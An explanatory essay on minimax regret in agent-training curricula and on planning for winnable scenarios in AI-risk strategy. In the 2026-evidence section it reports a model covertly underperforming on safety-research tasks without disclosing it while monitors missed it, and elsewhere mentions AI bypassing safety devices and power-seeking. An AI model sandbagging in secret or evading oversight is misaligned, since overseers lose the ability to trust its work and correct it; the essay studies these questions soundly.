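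A planner with a complete table can break the tie by looking at the ordinary maze, but an agent in training cannot, because it learns only from the tasks it receives. Once its maximum regret falls to 1, the generator keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent stops improving on ordinary mazes.

The paper's remedy is to train in rounds. The first round is ordinary minimax regret training. The second round fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the first round's tasks, and the generator then looks for the largest regret among the remaining tasks. Further rounds repeat the process. The agent's overall maximum regret stays as small as possible, and its largest regret on the remaining tasks cannot rise.

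Holding the earlier behaviour fixed matters because applying minimax regret again partway through a task can undo a good plan. Suppose a person must bet $100 on whether the world is in state A or state B, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting with the signal wins $98 on average in either state, which is a regret of only $2 compared with knowing the state. But if the person waits for the signal and then applies minimax regret as though either state were still possible, either bet could have a regret of $200, so they would ignore the signal and toss a coin.

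The researchers tested the remedy, ReMiDi, on tasks designed to contain irreducible regret. In one, the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The generator can reveal the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the stakes by ten. A random guess has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible, so a generator that maximises regret nearly always hides the answer. Agents trained that way did no better than chance even when they could see the answer. The ReMiDi agents got every visible answer right and matched the other agents on the hidden ones, where any agent has to guess.

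In a second test, four simulated robots learned to walk while the generator disturbed their movements. The generator could instead set a guessing task that won or lost them 10,000 points and had far more regret than walking. The table shows average walking scores without disturbances, over ten random seeds.

| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
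| Maximin | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

ReMiDi also did better in the mazes. In one version, the generator could blindfold the agent, and ordinary regret training used blindfolded mazes almost exclusively. Agents trained this way still solved many of the test mazes, so training on the wrong tasks does not always ruin an agent.

The researchers note that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of them, a single agent could do well on every task. They add that imperfect estimates of regret had also made the problem less severe, and they expect it to matter more as the estimates improve.

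### Errors in estimating regret

PAIRED measures regret against what the second agent can do, which may be less than the best possible performance. If a maze has a solution that neither agent finds, both score zero and the maze looks futile. Whether a scenario counts as futile depends on the option list, and in PAIRED the second agent's abilities determine that list.

Later methods mostly replaced the second agent with regret estimates that take less compute. They generate random tasks, store those with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. One common estimate measures how far the agent's score exceeds the score it forecast. Another compares the agent's highest score so far on the task with that forecast.

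Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these estimates on a simulated robot that must navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 tasks, with equal numbers at each level of difficulty for the agent. The estimate based on the highest score was unrelated to whether the agent could solve a task only sometimes, and it rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The estimate based on exceeding the forecast did only a little better. As a result, agents spent most of their time on tasks they had already mastered. Across four versions of the method, the average success rate on the stored tasks was between 84% and 97%.

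The researchers blamed the regret estimates rather than minimax regret itself. In one version, they scored each task by the agent's failure rate, $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate, and used only tasks they had confirmed were solvable. On these tasks the score is close to true regret, and the resulting agents performed about as well as the best method in the study. The same score worked badly when impossible tasks were included, because an agent always fails them and the generator therefore tended to select them.

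The failure rate measures regret against an imaginary agent that succeeds at every task. This has the same effect as the miracle option in the strategy example, which turned minimax regret into maximin. Minimax regret ignores impossible tasks only if it measures regret against performance that an agent could actually achieve.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced estimated regret with a score they call learnability, which is

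$$p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability is zero for tasks the agent always fails or always solves, and highest for those it solves half the time. On four sets of tasks, agents trained with learnability did better than those trained with estimated regret, particularly on the solvable tasks that each agent found hardest. But training with learnability gives no guarantee about maximum regret, and it does not solve the T-maze problem, because an agent that tosses a coin there succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible learnability.

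Researchers have kept looking for better estimates. *TRACED* (2025) proposes one for complex tasks where nobody knows the best possible behaviour. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that agents usually do worse than they forecast on hard tasks, whereas the older estimates rise when agents do better than they forecast. Their measure compares the highest forecast the agent makes during an attempt with what it then achieves. They tested it on mazes with a locked door, where only a few random layouts require the agent to fetch the key. Agents trained with the new measure did much better than agents trained with the older estimates. Agents trained with learnability also did poorly.

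The new measure can overrate impossible tasks because the agent's forecasts may be too optimistic. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any task the agent has never solved. This removes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones the agent has not yet solved. A planner who calls a scenario hopeless because every strategy tried so far has failed makes the same approximation and has far fewer chances to correct it.

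### Where the method stands in 2026

Recent papers use measures based on success as well as regret. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes regret as theoretically principled and learnability as more empirically motivated, and builds its own training system on the learnability method. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also adopts learnability, citing Rutherford and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats regret and success as the two common categories of measure.

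The broadest recent comparison gives PAIRED little support. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five random seeds for each combination. No method was among the best on every robot and type of test. The method that led most often was a hand-designed scheme that moves a robot to harder ground when it succeeds and easier ground when it fails. PAIRED was among the best on only one robot, Spot, where all fourteen methods scored within 3.8 percentage points of one another on the main test.

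On that test, which used fairly easy random terrain, PAIRED did worse than ordinary random training on three of the five robots. On structured terrain that no method had trained on, it did better than random training on three. PAIRED also needs twice as much simulation because it trains the second agent.

Random training over the full range of difficulty was never among the best methods. On the Go1 robot, its success rate on the main test was 34.9%, compared with 61.6% for random training on easy terrain alone. Much of the hardest terrain may have been close to impossible, since the best method solved 19% of it on Go1 and no method solved more than 5% on three of the other robots.

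For an agent in training, then, impossible tasks have a drawback that futile scenarios do not have in a decision table, because each attempt uses up some of the agent's limited practice.

### Why the results only partly carry over to AI strategy

A government has a similar problem when it decides which scenarios to study or rehearse. A week-long crisis exercise that every team loses, whatever it does, teaches staff little about which strategy to choose. The T-maze result also suggests that if exercises always concentrate on the largest regret, officials may keep returning to a dilemma they cannot resolve, such as whether they are in the Solvable or the Rival scenario, and neglect smaller problems they could fix.

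The experiments are much weaker evidence about which rule a government should use to make its final choice. The hopper's score fell to zero under maximin partly because the generator was making the task impossible, and nothing comparable is making alignment harder in response to a government's plans. The hopper also had to learn by succeeding, whereas a planner can compare options in a table without practising them.

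Training also allows repeated attempts. Each run in the four-legged robot study lasted at least 300 million steps, and a fall wasted only computing time. A country that loses control of an advanced AI system may not get another attempt. A planner can't use good average results over millions of trials to judge how cautious to be about a single irreversible decision.

Finally, researchers can measure regret, at least in simple tasks. A computer can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, find the shortest one and compare it with the agent's route. Nobody can run the same year of AI development twice, once with racing and once with preparing, and compare the results. The regrets in a strategy table come from people's judgements about the payoffs. If the list of strategies leaves out an achievable way of preventing a catastrophe, there is no second agent to find it.

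## Planning for the winnable cases in AI strategy

In each of the Hopeless and Default success columns, every option leads to the same result. Few writers on AI hold either view so strictly. The best-known pessimists think catastrophe is very likely but still recommend ways to reduce the risk, and optimists about alignment usually assume that somebody does the safety work.

### Pessimists who still recommend something

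Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to the hopeless view in an April 2022 post that urged people to help humanity "die with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) reads the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival; and that people will pursue that aim best if they think of it as dying with dignity.

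If $P$ is the probability of survival, its log odds are

$$\log_2\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Doubling a small chance of survival adds about one bit of log-odds, whether the chance starts at one in a thousand or one in a million. Yudkowsky suggested counting these bits as dignity, so that people could see progress even while survival remained very unlikely. On a payoff scale where survival is worth 100 points, one bit adds 17 points if it raises the chance from 50% to 67%, but only 0.01 points if it raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%. In the second case, the choice is nearly futile on that scale.

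Log odds may help people stay motivated, but they are a poor guide to gambles. Suppose one policy leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, and another leads to a 0.5% chance for certain. The first policy gives a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but its average log odds are lower (−8.3 against −7.6), so a planner who maximised average log odds would choose the second. Yudkowsky accepts that probability is what matters in the long run and recommends log odds only as a short-term guide.

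In the same post, Yudkowsky predicted that if two leading laboratories stopped, a third would destroy the world about a year later. On that view, halting alone is nearly futile. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) also saw no option of "everyone" retreating to safe, weak systems, so his list of options did not include a worldwide halt.

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares made it their main recommendation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains why they expect technical plans to fail. Developers train a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, without understanding how the result works, and can select only for its outward behaviour. Evolution selected people who liked sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented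 sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with much more power than it had in training will pursue something equally far from what its developers wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the word "if" in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deliberately, and they point to the Cold War and the ozone layer as crises that humanity handled. MIRI includes a draft treaty in the book's online resources, and the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast summarised Soares's position as extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky called any political result short of an effective treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". Their view corresponds to the Hopeless column when the list of options includes a global moratorium.

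Critics dispute how sure anyone can be of this. A Lawfare review notes that the authors are confident of disaster while worrying only about hypothetical systems far more capable than any that exist. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, calls the belief that everyone is virtually certain to die soon both wrong and very damaging if many people adopt it. It objects that readers gave the 2022 post weight because of who wrote it, though the post contained little argument.

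*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before the release of ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, supposes that Yudkowsky's outlook is right and looks for actions that would still be useful. One is to spend more on alignment research. The author guesses that the world spends $100 million a year on it and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Spending $2 billion a year would then make research about 4.5 times as fast, so five years would achieve what would otherwise take 22. The other is to delay dangerous AI through export controls, public pressure or treating projects to build it as governments treat nuclear proliferation. One reply warned that restricting hardware could push researchers to find more efficient methods, which might bring the danger closer. Here "futile" describes the current research effort, and the outcome still depends on what people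 do.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years. They find four main paths and treat them as layers of protection, so humanity survives if any one of them holds.

| Path | Why humanity survives | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very little, as far as doom is concerned |
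| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Using AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Monitoring systems and preventing accidents |

A technical plateau is the closest of these to a default-success scenario, since nobody has to do anything to avoid extinction. Even then, Cappelen and colleagues think safety work should address lesser harms such as misinformation, so the scenario is only nearly futile. The hopeless end of their range is not strictly futile either, because they say people should still try to delay the catastrophe if all four paths fail.

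The other three paths depend heavily on what people choose to do. A ban requires governments to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Accidents might persuade governments, but air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and governments have not banned its sources. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 years.

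The probability of doom is the product of the chances that each path fails, given that the earlier ones have failed:

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-t)(1-c)(1-a)(1-v)$$

Here $t$, $c$, $a$ and $v$ are the chances of success for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Someone who gives each path a 10% chance gets a 66% probability of doom. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

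The formula also shows how much a given improvement would lower the probability of doom. If better research raised the chance of alignment by 10 percentage points, that probability would fall by 7.3 points for the first person, 1.25 points for the second and 0.01 points for the third. The pessimist therefore has the most to gain from acting, provided that research can raise the chance by that much. A pessimist is a fatalist only if they also believe that nothing can change any of the four numbers. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a note that the probability of doom under each safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than a single overall figure.

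### Could alignment succeed by default?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out three cases in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In the optimistic case, existing techniques were already largely sufficient for alignment, though Anthropic still expected problems from misuse and from shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe was plausible but a great deal of scientific work could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody could solve the problem. Anthropic thought it could still help in that case by gathering evidence that safety techniques could not work and sounding the alarm, so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

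Svarc's more recent *Defending Alignment* defends optimism against Cappelen and colleagues, who argued that AI systems will come into conflict with people because companies will train them to serve some people against others, and because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire power. Svarc answers that nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but that this alone does not show they will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts destruction must describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of particular kinds of leader.

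Svarc treats the argument about power in the same way. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To support a conclusion about extinction, the argument needs a much stronger premise, that for a wide range of goals an AI's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that premise in the original paper.

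Cappelen and colleagues also doubted the training method in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Their evidence included a list of almost 100 cases in which AI systems had gone wrong, but Svarc replies that half of these predate the method. Cappelen and colleagues cite another paper as well, and in one of its clearer examples, a model learned the wrong goal of asking the user at least one question before doing a sum.

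These replies weaken an argument for doom, but they don't show that AI will be safe whatever people do. Svarc makes no specific claim about what future AI systems will want, and assumes that developers will have made "non-trivial efforts" at alignment. A planner persuaded by Svarc should raise the payoff of Prepare in worlds where alignment is in doubt. To give Race the same high payoff, the planner would need a separate reason to think that developers in a hurry would still make enough of that effort.

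### What the 2026 evidence suggests

Recent experiments show that developers' choices affect how models behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Two reasonable-looking training methods therefore produced different results. At least for models of this strength, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment is either automatic or impossible.

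*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, reported in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that things improve by themselves. On matched coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it described the work as safety research, and the model did not disclose that it was doing worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so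 the finding bears on oversight as much as on alignment. It doesn't show that the model wanted to harm anyone, since the drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

In an October review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, today's low risk is weak evidence that stronger models will be safe, and so for default success, because developers are working to remove the limits that keep the risk low.

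These results don't settle what would happen with systems much more capable than people, but they make it hard to justify putting nearly all the probability on the two futile columns, because the models' behaviour still changes with what developers do.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish replied to Yudkowsky by recommending a habit from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose. It is better to work out which future cards would still make a win possible, called outs, and plan for one of them to turn up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a name that would motivate more people.

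The informal argument for applying it to AI runs as follows:

1. In some scenarios, catastrophe follows whatever anyone does.
2. In those scenarios, no option is better than any other.
3. Scenarios in which no option is better than any other should not affect the choice.
4. So people should act as if the world can be saved.

The first premise is about the world, and a planner can accept it without knowing how many such scenarios there are. The second holds only if the scenarios are strictly futile for every option on the list, including any that use up money or freedom before the end. The third is correct under both expected value and minimax regret, as long as the choice doesn't affect which scenario comes true. Without that condition, the argument has the same flaw as the Idle Argument.

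The premises allow a planner to ignore futile scenarios, where the choice of option makes no difference, but the conclusion is to ignore unwinnable ones. A scenario where success happens by default is winnable but futile. If the options score 0, 5 and 30, none of them wins, but the choice still matters. In a card game, every unwinnable scenario is also futile, because a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. A planner who cares how bad a defeat is should consider every scenario where the choice matters, even if the best available outcome is still bad.

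### Which scenarios a planner may drop

Let $W$ be the set of responsive scenarios and $p(W)$ their total probability. Under expected value, the futile scenarios cancel, so the lead of option $a$ over option $b$ is

$$\sum_{s\in W} p(s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]$$

Acting as if one of the responsive scenarios must be true means dividing each of their probabilities by $p(W)$. This divides the whole sum by a positive number, so the lead keeps its sign and the ranking stays the same. If the planner removes a responsive scenario or changes the odds between those that remain, the proof fails and the ranking may change.

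Suppose the planner gives Hopeless 90%, Solvable 2% and Rival 8%. Prepare scores 60 more than Race in Solvable and 20 less in Rival.

| What the planner assumes | Solvable | Rival | Prepare's lead over Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scenarios are possible | 2% | 8% | −0.4 |
| The situation is not hopeless | 20% | 80% | −4 |
| The situation is not hopeless, and the rest are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 20 |
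| Alignment is solvable | 100% | 0% | 60 |

Race is ahead in the first two rows, and its lead is ten times larger in the second. In the last two rows, the planner has also changed the odds between Solvable and Rival, and Prepare is ahead. A planner who most hoped to beat the rival would make the opposite mistake if Solvable were more likely.

Dividing by $p(W)$ also inflates every lead, which matters if the planner compares the lead with a burden that people bear in every scenario.

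Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so the planner only has to keep every responsive scenario. Removing one can change the choice. For example, if the planner drops Solvable, Race has no regret in any remaining scenario and replaces Prepare as the choice.

### Betting on one hope

Yudkowsky's main objection to this style of reasoning was that people go further than ignoring hopeless worlds. They assume that their own clever scheme will work, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway, and then assume away the next unwelcome fact for the same reason. Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each have only a 0.8% chance of all being true, and a plan made for that case may be useless in all the others where people could have survived. Keeping every responsive scenario means assuming that at least one hope comes true, whereas these people assume that all of theirs do.

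Ladish agrees that people should not do this and distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. The formula supports the distinction. If a condition holds in every responsive scenario, planning as if it were true excludes none of those scenarios and keeps their relative odds the same, however unlikely the condition is. For example, if every path to survival required at least one government to take the danger seriously, a planner could safely assume that one would. But it is hard to establish that there is no other path.

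A Magic player can play to outs because the player knows which cards are in the deck. One commenter on Ladish's post objected that nobody knows all the outs in AI, and that playing to the ones a person can think of may ruin others. Suppose a planner knows of two outs, each with a probability of 2%, and thinks there is a further 6% chance of a winnable scenario that nobody has described. A specialised plan scores 60 in the first out and 0 everywhere else. A flexible plan, such as training skilled researchers and building trust between laboratories, scores 20 in each known out and 15 in the undescribed scenarios. The specialised plan has the higher expected score if the planner counts only the known outs (1.2 against 0.8), but the flexible plan does if the planner also counts the undescribed scenarios (1.7 against 1.2).

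Another commenter noted that one of the outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary good play is better than a desperate gamble. Yudkowsky gave similar advice, since he expected any surviving world to be one where people had kept working on the problem as they saw it and were ready to use an unexpected piece of luck. Ladish answers the objection that someone with no outs should spend the time looking for them. That is a good plan, but as the commenters observed, it is close to giving up the card-game advice.

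### Reckless plans

A drastic plan can seem to have no downside if everyone is doomed anyway. Suppose a government considers attacking a rival's data centres. The attack offers a 2% chance of survival in Hopeless, but it does great harm in the other scenarios because it may start a war.

| Option | Solvable (4%) | Rival (4%) | Default success (2%) | Hopeless (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
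| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Attack | 30 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 4.6 |

Prepare is better even though the planner is 90% sure that it will fail. If the planner treats 90% as certainty, the attack scores 2 points and Prepare scores 0. If the other three scenarios stay in the same proportions, the attack is justified only when the probability of Hopeless is above about 96%. Adding the attack to the list also makes Default success responsive, so a pessimist who had dropped that scenario would overlook 60 points of possible harm.

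Under minimax regret, Prepare has a regret of 2 in Hopeless and the attack has a regret of 60 in Default success, so the rule rejects the attack. The rule would not reject it if the planner valued survival in Hopeless at several thousand points without changing the values in the other columns, which is the scaling error that is easy to make with nearly futile scenarios.

Ladish answered the worry about recklessness by arguing that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. A commenter replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one. Ladish responded that such people tend to carry out their plans badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is limited comfort, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway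 killed more than a dozen people. Yudkowsky took a firmer position, arguing that breaking ethical rules makes sense, if ever, only when it would save the world, and that in practice it won't.

### What failed efforts use up

A card player who would otherwise lose gives up nothing by trying an unlikely way to win. A commenter on Ladish's post pointed out that this is often untrue in life, where the worst kind of win may be no better than the best kind of loss. An action that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might justify a lot of hardship, but one that raises it by 0.02 percentage points might not. If survival is worth 100 points, the gains are 2 points and 0.02 points. If each action also loses 1 point in every scenario, only the first is worth taking under expected value, whereas both are worth taking under the rule "win if possible". The 25% threshold for Prepare came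 from the same expected-value comparison.

Failed efforts can also use up other people's chances. A second commenter expected that a hundred people, each playing to a different out, would work at cross-purposes. In discussing survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device prevents an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system that can bypass the device destroys humanity. People counting on a ban may therefore prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents over licences that prevent them, while people counting on oversight will want the licences. Each group could be acting sensibly and still make the other's out less likely.

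The example shows that a planner has to score each policy on all the paths at once. A licensing scheme that helps oversight a little but greatly damages the prospects for a ban could be worse than no scheme, and a planner who assumed that oversight was the only hope would miss this. The example does not show that governments should let accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues say that stopping a particular accident avoids real harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

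### Minimax regret in published work on AI strategy

No published study appears to use minimax regret to choose between AI strategies. Dominitz and Manski's paper on superintelligence discusses the rule, but it is about how well people and machines can make decisions when data are missing. The work on training agents uses minimax regret to select tasks, which is a different problem. Ladish's argument and Yudkowsky's objections are both about probabilities, so they concern expected value rather than minimax regret.

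A study of this kind would need a list of strategies, a set of scenarios and a payoff for each pair, as the British electricity planners had. Three of the four survival stories couldn't be used as scenarios unchanged, because they depend partly on what people decide. The analysts would have to replace "humanity bans the research", for example, with whether other major powers would keep to a ban if one country proposed it. They would also have to assign a number to survival without advanced AI.
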